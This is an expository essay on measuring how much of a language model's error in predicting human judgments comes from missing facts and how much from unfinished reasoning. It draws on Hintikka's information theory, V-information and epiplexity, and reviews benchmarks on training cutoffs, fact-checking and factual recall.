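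Hintikka's repair distinguishes depth information, which is everything logic could ever extract from a sentence, from surface information, which is only the explicit part. *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* (Hintikka, 2005) explains the difference in terms of possibilities. A sentence may exclude a possibility that seems open until someone does the inference. These possibilities count as open in surface information but not in depth information. Someone who hasn't yet worked out the clock angle has to treat both "yes" and "no" as possible answers to the question about Moscow. The calculation eliminates one of them, which raises surface information and leaves depth information unchanged. A reasoning gap is roughly the difference between depth and surface information.

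Hintikka's measure covers very little. Surface information grows only when an inference brings new individuals into the argument, as when a proof in geometry adds a point to the figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson's 2008 criticism that only some of the deductions involving relations between things get a value above 0. Every deduction in propositional logic, the logic of truth tables, gets 0, and so does every deduction that involves only the properties of single things. A value of 0 seems fair for "if spending rose, the claim is false; spending rose; so the claim is false", but much less fair for a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no unknowns, whose truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰.

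D'Agostino and Floridi make this their main objection. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast general method for problems like the puzzle would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore rank inferences by how much "virtual information" they need, meaning temporary assumptions that the premises don't contain. For example, if we know that *A* or *B* is true, that *A* implies *C* and that *B* implies *C*, we have to suppose *A* and derive *C*, then do the same with *B*. One layer of supposing takes little computation, but the amount grows as suppositions nest inside each other. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) proposed a version for first-order logic to replace Hintikka's.

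Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, argues that the distinction is misleading because there is only one kind of information. On this view, the premises already contain the conclusion, and deduction is how a person discovers this. Whether or not this is right as philosophy, it suggests a good way to set up a measurement, which is to keep a single notion of information and attribute the limits to the predictor that has to use it.

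### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do exactly this. They start from a set *V* of permitted prediction rules, which they call a predictive family. Each rule *f* takes an input *x* and gives a probability to every possible outcome. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can reach:

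*H*(*Y* | *X*; *V*) = minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of log₂ 1/*f*[*x*](*y*).

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the rule, given *x*, assigns to the outcome *y* that actually occurs. V-information is the improvement that the input makes possible:

*I*(*X* → *Y*; *V*) = *H*(*Y* | no input; *V*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*; *V*).

If *V* contains every possible rule, both quantities reduce to Shannon's.

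Their opening example is a set of encrypted messages, *X*, intercepted from an opponent whose plans are *Y*. The messages are highly informative about the plans in Shannon's sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they provide about 0 bits of usable information if *V* is a family of prediction rules that can process ordinary language but can't break the cipher. If *t* is the decryption, then *I*(*t*(*X*) → *Y*; *V*) is greater than *I*(*X* → *Y*; *V*), although decrypting is only a calculation. This violates the data processing inequality, which can't hold for any measure in which computation can increase information.

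Two properties of V-entropy matter for the gaps. First, enlarging the family of rules never raises the entropy. If *V* is part of a larger family *U*, then *H*(*Y* | *X*; *U*) ≤ *H*(*Y* | *X*; *V*), because every rule in *V* is also in *U*. Second, extra input never raises the entropy, as long as the family meets a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. This condition requires that, for any probabilities a rule gives after seeing some input, the family also contains a rule that gives those probabilities regardless of the input.

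Let *Q* be the question, *E* the judge's evidence and *Y* the judge's verdict. Let *direct* be the family in which a model answers at once, and *thinking* the larger family in which it may first write intermediate text up to some limit. Then

- thinking removes *H*(*Y* | *Q*; *direct*) − *H*(*Y* | *Q*; *thinking*) bits;
- evidence removes *H*(*Y* | *Q*; *thinking*) − *H*(*Y* | *Q*, *E*; *thinking*) bits.

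Thinking enlarges the family and evidence enlarges the input, so on average neither gap can be negative. On a single question, extra facts can still make a forecast worse, as the early dip in Massachusetts spending could have done.

### When the family is one pretrained model

Xu and colleagues mostly define their families by mathematical form, such as linear rules or neural networks of a certain design. For a language model, the useful family is every predictor that someone can reach from a given set of pretrained weights by prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) mention a similar possibility, a family of all the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network design.

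This choice makes background knowledge part of *V*. Every rule in the family can use the facts stored in the weights, so the V-information that Romney's sentence carries about Alice's verdict depends on whether the model has stored the Massachusetts budget. The sentence contains no budget totals, but it prompts a model that has stored them to recall them, and whatever the model then recalls counts as usable information in the sentence.

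Fine-tuning needs a limit. If *V* included a copy of the model fine-tuned on the Massachusetts accounts, or on Alice's own verdicts, that copy would achieve the minimum and the information gap would vanish by definition, which is the same problem as with the lookup table. Whoever measures the gap therefore has to fix which examples fine-tuning may use, and then test on different questions. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one copy of a model with the input and one without it, then compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct answers on held-out examples. Such estimates contain some error. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on it that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but the bound is looser for richer families, and a family built from a large language model is very rich.

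Full fine-tuning can teach a network to ignore useless input, but a prompted model may be distracted by many notes and forecast worse with them than without them. The notes would then seem to carry negative information. We can restore optional ignorance by also allowing a prompt that leaves them out.

Some families of this kind are nested. Whatever a model can do with 100 words of thinking, it can also do with a limit of 1,000, since it may stop early. The families for two models with different knowledge generally aren't nested. The older model may have memorised state budgets from the 1980s that the recent one has lost, while the recent one has totals for 2007 that weren't in the older one's training data. Each family then contains rules that the other lacks, so we can't use the result about larger families to tell which model will do better, and we have to test both on the questions we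 care about. This holds even if the recent model was trained on everything the older one was, because it might not have retained it all.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that one family of predictors can be a poor substitute for another. Some methods for making algorithms fairer transform people's data until a chosen neural network can no longer predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, these methods hid the attribute well from the kind of network they had trained against, but other kinds of network could still recover it.

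### Missing facts and unfinished work look alike

A model may give a verdict a 50% probability because it lacks a fact or because it hasn't finished working out the answer, and the forecast is the same in both cases. An extreme example from cryptography is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

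Finzi and colleagues define a measure that treats these strings as random. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*),

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data. For the chosen program, the average on the right is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that an observer with that much time can't predict. The program's length is the epiplexity, the structure that such an observer can learn. Counting the length also deals with lookup tables, because a table of verdicts has to pay for its own entries.

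Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string. The string's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy of such a string is close to its full length, here about a million bits, for observers limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).

With unlimited computing time, an observer who has the generator's program but not the seed could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and would still be uncertain by 256 bits, which is the information gap. The remaining 999,744 bits or so are a reasoning gap. If the string had come from a million coin tosses, the whole million bits would have been an information gap. An observer with little computing time predicts both strings about equally badly and can't tell which one it has. If it is given the seed, however, a quick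 computation removes nearly all its error on the generated string. So 256 bits of evidence can remove about a million bits of a limited predictor's error, which is far more than the information gap.

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to produce a similar effect in language models. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. They quickly learned to predict well on a rule that produces a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on another, rule 30. There are only 256 such rules, so a predictor with unlimited time to reason could identify the right one from the examples and compute every row exactly. The models' error on rule 30 was therefore entirely a reasoning gap, although it looked like noise.

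In another experiment, the researchers hid *h* of the starting cells and had a model predict a row of 32 cells after four updates of rule 30. Its loss eventually levelled off at *h* bits, the amount of information missing. Until then, the loss above *h* came from computation the model hadn't learned to do, and the compute needed to reach that level grew exponentially with *h*. Someone who stopped training early could not have told from the loss alone how much of it was due to the missing information.

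Most of that computing went into training, whereas a reasoning gap in a finished model concerns the computing it does to answer a question. Time-bounded entropy puts one limit on both kinds of computing. V-entropy limits only the computing needed to answer, and Finzi and colleagues object that its minimum may therefore belong to a rule that would take too much computing for anyone to find. The objection is less serious for a model that already exists, because its developer has already done the pretraining. It still applies to the search for the best prompt or the best fine-tuned copy, so the average loss we measure is likely to be somewhat higher than the true V-entropy.

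A loss figure alone can't separate the two gaps, so we have to measure the loss under different conditions. We can give the model time to think, or give it the judge's evidence, and see how far its loss falls.

### An example in bits

Suppose we have many questions like Romney's, and a judge has called half of the statements true and half false. (Alice gives probabilities, but plain verdicts keep the arithmetic simple.) For each question, we record the probability *p* that a model assigned to the judge's verdict. The model's loss on that question is log₂ 1/*p*, and we average this over the questions. A model that always assigns 50% has an average loss of 1 bit.

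The probabilities below are invented. They are geometric means, which, unlike ordinary averages, convert exactly into average bits. A model that gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.99 in one case and 0.01 in another has an ordinary average of 0.5, which converts to 1 bit, but its average loss is about 3.3 bits because confident mistakes add so much loss. The older model's training text ends before the events in the questions, and the recent model's includes plenty of text about them.

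| What the model gets | Older model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answering directly | 0.5 (1.000 bits) | 0.7 (0.515 bits) |
| Question, with thinking | 0.6 (0.737 bits) | 0.88 (0.184 bits) |
| Question and evidence, with thinking | 0.9 (0.152 bits) | 0.9 (0.152 bits) |

For the older model, thinking removes 0.263 bits and the evidence then removes another 0.585. General knowledge helps the model somewhat in assessing a politician's boast, but most of the reduction comes from seeing the figures. For the recent model, thinking removes 0.330 bits and the evidence then removes only another 0.032.

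Without seeing the question, neither model could achieve a loss below 1 bit. If both are allowed to think, the V-information in the questions is therefore 0.263 bits for the older model and 0.816 bits for the recent one. The questions are identical, so the difference comes from the models' knowledge and their skill in using it. Both models finish with a loss of 0.152 bits, some of which may reflect uncertainty about the judge.

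These numbers put limits on the gaps but don't measure them exactly. With more time to think, the older model might have done better than 0.6, so its reasoning gap is at least 0.263 bits and its information gap is at most 0.737 bits. The 0.585 bits may not all be due to missing facts either, because evidence can save work, as the seed does. For example, Alice's notes may record that spending rose by 24%, which anyone with the two yearly totals could have calculated.

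### Reversing the order

Suppose the recent model gets the evidence but has to answer directly, and scores 0.85, a loss of 0.234 bits. If it can think after getting the evidence, it reaches 0.9, as before.

| Recent model | Thinking removes | Evidence removes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking first | 0.330 bits | 0.032 bits |
| Evidence first | 0.082 bits | 0.280 bits |

The total is about 0.363 bits in both rows, but 0.248 of those bits count toward whichever step comes first, thinking or reading the notes. The recent model has stored many of the facts that the judge looked up, so it can recall them if it thinks first, and the notes then add little. If it reads the notes first, it no longer needs to recall those facts. The split depends on the order whenever thinking and evidence can each supply the same fact.

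This kind of overlap also occurs between two parts of an input. Zhang and colleagues studied a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. For a small language model, the whole tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and the offensive words alone contained 0.563. The rest of the tweet therefore adds less than 0.09 bits once the model has those words. It could still be informative by itself, since other words may point to the same label. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between a sufficient feature, which contains all the usable information even if other parts of the input repeat some of it, and an exclusive one, which is the only part of the input that contains any.

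The order can also matter for the opposite reason, that thinking helps more once the model has evidence to work through. Suppose the older model gets the evidence but has to answer directly, and reaches only 0.65 because a table of budget figures is of little use until someone has worked through it. The evidence then removes 0.379 bits and thinking removes another 0.469, compared with 0.263 when thinking came first. The split is the same in both orders only if there is no overlap or dependence of this kind, or if the effects happen to cancel out.

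In these examples the order changes the split but not the total, because both orders end with the model thinking about the question and the evidence. Finzi and colleagues describe a case in which the total also changes. The task is to predict two large prime numbers and their product, one after the other. Factorising the product to find the primes is far harder than multiplying the primes to get the product. In Shannon's theory the total uncertainty is the same in either order, but Finzi and colleagues prove, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that it can differ for an observer with limited time.

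For the recent model, evidence adds 0.032 bits if the model already thinks, and thinking adds 0.082 bits if the model already has the evidence. Someone deciding whether to add one to the other needs these figures. Averaging the two orders would give 0.206 bits to thinking and 0.156 to evidence, but those averages don't help with any practical choice.

An information gap is error that no amount of thinking removes, so it has to be measured after the predictor has thought. Measured this way, the recent model's gap is at most 0.184 bits. The judge's research improves the older model's predictions by 0.585 bits but the recent model's by only 0.032. Thinking adds no new facts, so whatever the recent model used in place of that research must already have been in its weights or have followed from something in them.

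## How far a person's research becomes a model's recall

The recent model in that example barely needed the judge's notes, but the example's probabilities were invented. Whether a real model can recall what a person would have to research depends on what it learned in training. For Romney's claim, a model might have memorised PolitiFact's rating of False or the spending totals behind it. Or it might have learned only that politicians often exaggerate when they boast about cutting government.

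### Verdicts, evidence and general patterns

A stored verdict is the easiest of these to use. A model that has memorised the rating can predict PolitiFact's judgment without reasoning or information about the budget. The rating also helps predict Alice's conclusion, since she may find the same article. But it helps little with other claims and can mislead. Suppose Romney had said that his administration cut inflation-adjusted spending. Jacobson's inflation-adjusted figures show a slight fall, so Alice might accept that claim. A model that had memorised only that Romney's boast about spending was false would predict that she rejects it.

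A model that had stored the evidence could handle both versions. It could also predict the answer of a judge who reads the word "cut" more leniently than Alice does. But it would have to work out the answer each time, so storing the evidence can replace an information gap with a reasoning gap.

General patterns apply to any claim, including claims about events after the model's cutoff, but they can't distinguish a true claim from a false one of the same type. PolitiFact gave one of its two lowest ratings, False and Pants on Fire, to 45% of the claims that DeVerna and colleagues used to compare models. A predictor with only this base rate would have to give every claim the same odds of receiving one of those two ratings.

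*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that show the difference between stored evidence and general patterns. One question was whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. The model answered 100% because it recalled that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified the application, and it was right. The other was whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. That month was after the model's cutoff, so it reasoned from the past rate of about one signing a month, which gives a 63% chance (1 − *e*⁻¹) of at least one signing in any month. It settled on 67%, and no country signed. The method was reasonable, but it would have given much the same forecast for any other month.

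### The same questions on either side of a cutoff

Li and colleagues studied a shortcut for testing how well models forecast. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so some researchers ask models about past events and tell them to ignore anything they learned after a certain date. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model whose training text ends before the event.

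Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. Each model answered directly or after step-by-step reasoning, with or without an instruction to use only what was known before January 2023. The researchers ran each combination three times, averaged the forecasts and calculated the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the squared error from the Oxford and Ought study, with the outcome in place of a person's judgment. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

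On average, the models scored about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, where they did barely better than always predicting 50%. The newer questions weren't much harder for people. Metaculus forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer.

The most useful comparison here uses questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered that period, but GPT-5.1's ended in September.

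| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from October to December 2024 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
| Questions after both cutoffs | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Both models answered the same questions from about equally far ahead, so neither the wording nor the difficulty can explain the difference of 0.068 in the first row. Greater forecasting skill is also an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse where neither model could have read about the outcome, which leaves background knowledge. If GPT-5.1's small advantage in the second row also held for late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2's extra months of text lowered its error by nearly 0.09. Error also jumped at a different date for each model, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at January 2025. This is the pattern we would expect from the argument for relativity, because the same questions can leave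 a wider information gap for one predictor than for another.

The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than their cutoffs, and similar averages on the later questions don't guarantee similar skill on each subject. Li and colleagues also give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in others. If December is right, the model may have missed some of the outcomes. They label its late-2024 forecasts as simulated ignorance, which means it was told to ignore the knowledge that seems to have helped it. The earlier cutoff and this instruction would both tend to make the measured advantage too small.

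A more basic limit is that these are forecasts of events, and nobody's judgment enters the score. This hardly matters for many Metaculus questions, because a careful judge deciding whether Israel and Lebanon had agreed a ceasefire by a given date will look it up and report what happened. Romney's claim leaves much more room for judgment. The scores also don't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 remembered the outcomes themselves or only the news leading up to them.

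The instruction to ignore later knowledge closed 48% of the gap between the older and newer questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress, though they did not test this. About 98% of the models' reasoning made no reference to anything after the date in the instruction, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. The three models with special training in reasoning wrote the cleanest explanations but still had a larger remaining gap than the others when both groups reasoned step by step (0.097 compared with 0.067).

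We therefore can't measure what an older model would have lacked by telling a recent one to ignore later information. We need a model whose training text ends earlier.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Several groups have built such models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family with a separate model for each cutoff from 1999 to 2024. The models were all trained the same way, so comparing them avoids the main weakness of comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1.

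He and colleagues gave each model a list of three successive US presidents, with the years they took office, and had it fill in the next name. The models were right 67 times out of 83 for elections up to their cutoffs, and 0 times out of 73 for later elections. Many wrong answers repeated a president from the model's training data. For example, the models with cutoffs from 2002 to 2007 nearly always named George W. Bush as the president who took office after the 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections.

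A later cutoff did not always help. All the models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 named Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election, but those from 2015 to 2024 all answered "George W.", although their training data had far more text about Obama's presidency. That text almost certainly included the fact, so this looks like a recall failure. The models are also small, and their base version was trained on 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a commercial model of similar size was trained on about 31 times as many.

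Other groups have gone back much further. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They measured its loss in bits per byte on short descriptions of events between 1700 and 2025. This is the logarithmic loss from the example, expressed in bits and divided by the text's length in bytes. Models trained on historical text did worse on events after their cutoffs, while the loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat throughout.

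It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Scans of old books include library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes from later decades. Luo and colleagues report that another group's model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named who was US president in 1936. Models trained on old text are also less capable. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of that difference may come from unfamiliar modern wording, but a model with a very early cutoff may still forecast badly for reasons unrelated to missing facts.

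Closely spaced cutoffs are more useful for a claim like Romney's. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, also lists TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. A researcher could give the 2012 claim to the models with 2011 and 2013 cutoffs and compare their forecasts, although models this small may not have stored a state's spending totals, whatever their cutoff.

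### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's ratings

DeVerna and colleagues directly tested how well models predict human verdicts. They had 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek rate claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024, and compared the models on the same 6,137 claims. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire, or answer that they lacked the information to decide.

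The main score was macro F1. For each rating, precision is how often the model was correct when it used that rating, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, with each rating counted equally however common it is.

| Model | Closed-book | With web search | With summaries of fact-checks |
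|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

A predictor that always answered "False" would have been right for 31% of the claims. Of the standard models tested closed-book, only Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more often, at 32%. Always answering "False" would give a macro F1 of only 0.08, because it would never identify any of the other five ratings. The models had a higher macro F1, so they had learned something about which claims deserve which rating, but evidently not much, even though some of the ratings had been on the web for 17 years.

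The six-point scale explains part of this. A model that answers False when PolitiFact chose Pants on Fire gets no credit, although the two ratings are adjacent, and it could recall every relevant fact and still make that mistake.

Additional reasoning helped a little. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.38, against 0.26 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, against 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 0.01 over GPT-4o, and Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the standard one. If the standard models had known the facts and only failed to reason through them, we would expect larger gains. Most of the error therefore probably came from facts the models lacked or failed to recall, and from uncertainty about where PolitiFact sets the boundaries between its ratings.

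Web search produced a moderate gain overall, but the two GPT models improved a lot while Gemini's scores fell, perhaps because it rarely cited a source. The GPT results don't show how much evidence helps, because 44% to 46% of the answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. In those cases the search may have just found the verdict.

The same problem is more extreme in the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. With six summaries per claim, the right one was among them 98% of the time. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict.

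DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can work out the correct rating from evidence when they have good information. That may be true, but a score of 0.9 with the answer in the prompt isn't evidence for it. A proper test would remove the verdicts, which would take more than deleting the brackets, because GPT-3.5 was also instructed to give each article's main conclusion. Copying was also imperfect. With six summaries and web search, GPT-4o gave the rating Pants on Fire to only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated that way.

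### Newer models and newer claims

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of social media users, also uses PolitiFact's ratings. GPT-5.4 scored how misleading each of 2,159 claims was, and a cut-off divided the claims into two classes, true or mostly true and false or mostly false. Its macro F1 was 0.725, which isn't comparable with the scores on the six-point scale because telling two classes apart is much easier.

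The classes were also very uneven, with 1,958 false claims and 201 true ones. GPT-5.4 identified 91% of the false claims and 66% of the true ones, so it was right about 88% of the time. Calling every claim false would have been right 91% of the time. That constant answer can't identify any true claims, and GPT-5.4 identified many, but someone who looked only at the percentage correct would have credited GPT-5.4 with knowledge when knowing that most of the claims were false was enough to score as well.

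*VeriTaS*, by Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), is a better test of what search adds. It contains 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, with new ones added every quarter. Models rate each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (accurate), where 0 means there is too little information. The score is the average squared error, so a model that always answers 0 has an error of at most 1. The search condition excludes sources published after the claim, which should rule out the fact-check itself, although an older check of a similar claim could still turn up. The following errors are for claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's cutoff.

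| Model | Closed-book, false or misleading claims | Closed-book, accurate claims | Closed-book, all | With search, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.337 | 0.572 | 0.453 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.049 | 1.210 | 0.636 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.240 | 1.179 | 0.701 | 0.353 |

Search reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error by more than half, apparently without giving the model access to the verdicts. This supports the value of evidence much better than the summaries in the PolitiFact study do.

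In the closed-book test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated most of the new claims as false or misleading, so it was nearly perfect on those that were and very poor on the rest. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look wrong, and only about 0.3% of the reviews that Rothermel and colleagues collected concerned accurate ones. If the test had kept that proportion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error would be only about 0.05. Its error was higher because Rothermel and colleagues balanced the two groups, which gave its poor ratings of accurate claims much more weight.

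Rothermel and colleagues also tracked closed-book error over time. Averaged over the models, it rose from roughly 0.6 before each model's cutoff to above 0.8 after it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Real models therefore replace some of a fact-checker's research with recall, but this help disappears for claims after the cutoff. They suggest that the models had stored some of the claims and verdicts, though the results fit equally well with the models having stored evidence.

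The dataset could be used to test whether a model has stored the facts or only a claim's rating. To balance the groups, the researchers had language models write corrected versions of false claims, which make up about half the dataset. No fact-checker had published a rating for the corrected wording. A model that had stored only the original's false rating would tend to reject the correction too, while one that had stored the facts would accept it. The comparison would have to use claims from before the cutoff, and would be less reliable if the corrected sentences have a recognisable style.

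An earlier test, *RealFactBench* (2025), found a similar drop, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 70% on items from before 2024 to 49% on the most recent ones. These were different claims, so the later ones may also have been harder. A claim's date is also only a rough guide to whether a model could have learned the relevant facts in training. As *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out, a claim made after a model's cutoff can be about an event from before it. If a politician repeated Romney's boast tomorrow, the new claim would still be about the old spending totals.

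### What decides whether a model stores a fact

A model can only store facts that appear in its training text, so it can't recall facts first published after its training cutoff. How often a fact appears also matters, because training adjusts the weights only slightly with each passage. A fact repeated in thousands of documents has many more chances to be stored than one found in a single report.

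*SimpleQA Verified*, by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), consists largely of questions about facts at the rare end of this range. One of its 1,000 questions asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 basketball season (the answer is 25). The answers to some of these questions may be on only a few websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the original closed-book tests, at 55%. When Haas and colleagues let the models use tools such as search, the scores were nearly perfect, so nearly all the answers could be looked up.

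Haas and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, which lowers the scores, so the 55% is not an estimate of how many rare facts the model has stored. FACTS Parametric, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that tests recall, makes wrong answers easier to interpret by including only questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. A model has probably encountered those facts in training, so a wrong answer probably means it didn't store the fact or couldn't recall it.

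Larger models store more. Haas and colleagues tested several versions of the same models, listed here from the most capable to the cheapest.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10% | 24% |

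The second column matters because GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano declined to answer more than half the questions, and a model that declines to answer may still be able to make a useful guess. *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate set of runs by the research group Epoch AI, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI started telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The same instruction would help show what a predictor can draw on, because even an uncertain recollection can improve a forecast.

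Epoch AI also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, saw the benchmark's questions during training. That would be equivalent to a stored verdict, because a high score would then be no evidence of what else the model knows.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 specialist questions in subjects including law, health, business and software. Among models whose sizes are public, larger ones gave more correct answers but were not reliably better at declining to answer when they lacked the fact. A predictor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recall a fact.

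The best models in that first round answered 39% of the questions. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68%, even though in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Later cutoffs can explain only a little of this improvement. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts that first became public in 2025, so nearly all the answers were already available to the previous year's models. The newer models have mostly become better at storing or recalling facts that their predecessors could also have learned. A question's information gap can therefore close between model generations without anyone publishing anything new about it.

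These benchmarks may require more precision than is needed to predict judgments. The Massachusetts totals are the kind of rare figure that models often get wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* gives no credit for a vague answer such as "more than 50,000". But Alice doesn't need totals to the nearest million to reject Romney's claim. A model that remembers only that spending rose by about a quarter would fail a question about the 2007 budget, yet it would have the most important fact for predicting her decision.

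## Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model that gives the wrong total for the 2007 Massachusetts budget may have the right one in its weights. The same is probably true of the small models that named "George W." as the winner of the 2008 election. A benchmark score does not distinguish such an error from a missing fact, although correcting it would not require giving the model any new information.

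In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model never stored (the empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't reach (the lost keys). Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again.

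Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The model answers each question eight times without thinking, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of its answers to either question are right.

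Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one more casual. A model counts as knowing the fact if it is right more than half the time on all four. The standards for storing and knowing a fact differ because a single success is good evidence that a fact is stored, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.

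Each model took the knowledge tests with and without thinking, which gives five possible profiles for a fact. These are the percentages for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
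| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of the facts it had missed, and GPT-5 recalled 64%. The models specially trained to think recalled about 40% to 65%. For facts that the models had not encoded, thinking helped at most about a fifth of the time.

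The two Gemma models come from the same family and differ mainly in size. The larger one had stored many more facts but could not retrieve all of them, so it had far fewer missing facts than the smaller one but more that were stored and not retrievable.

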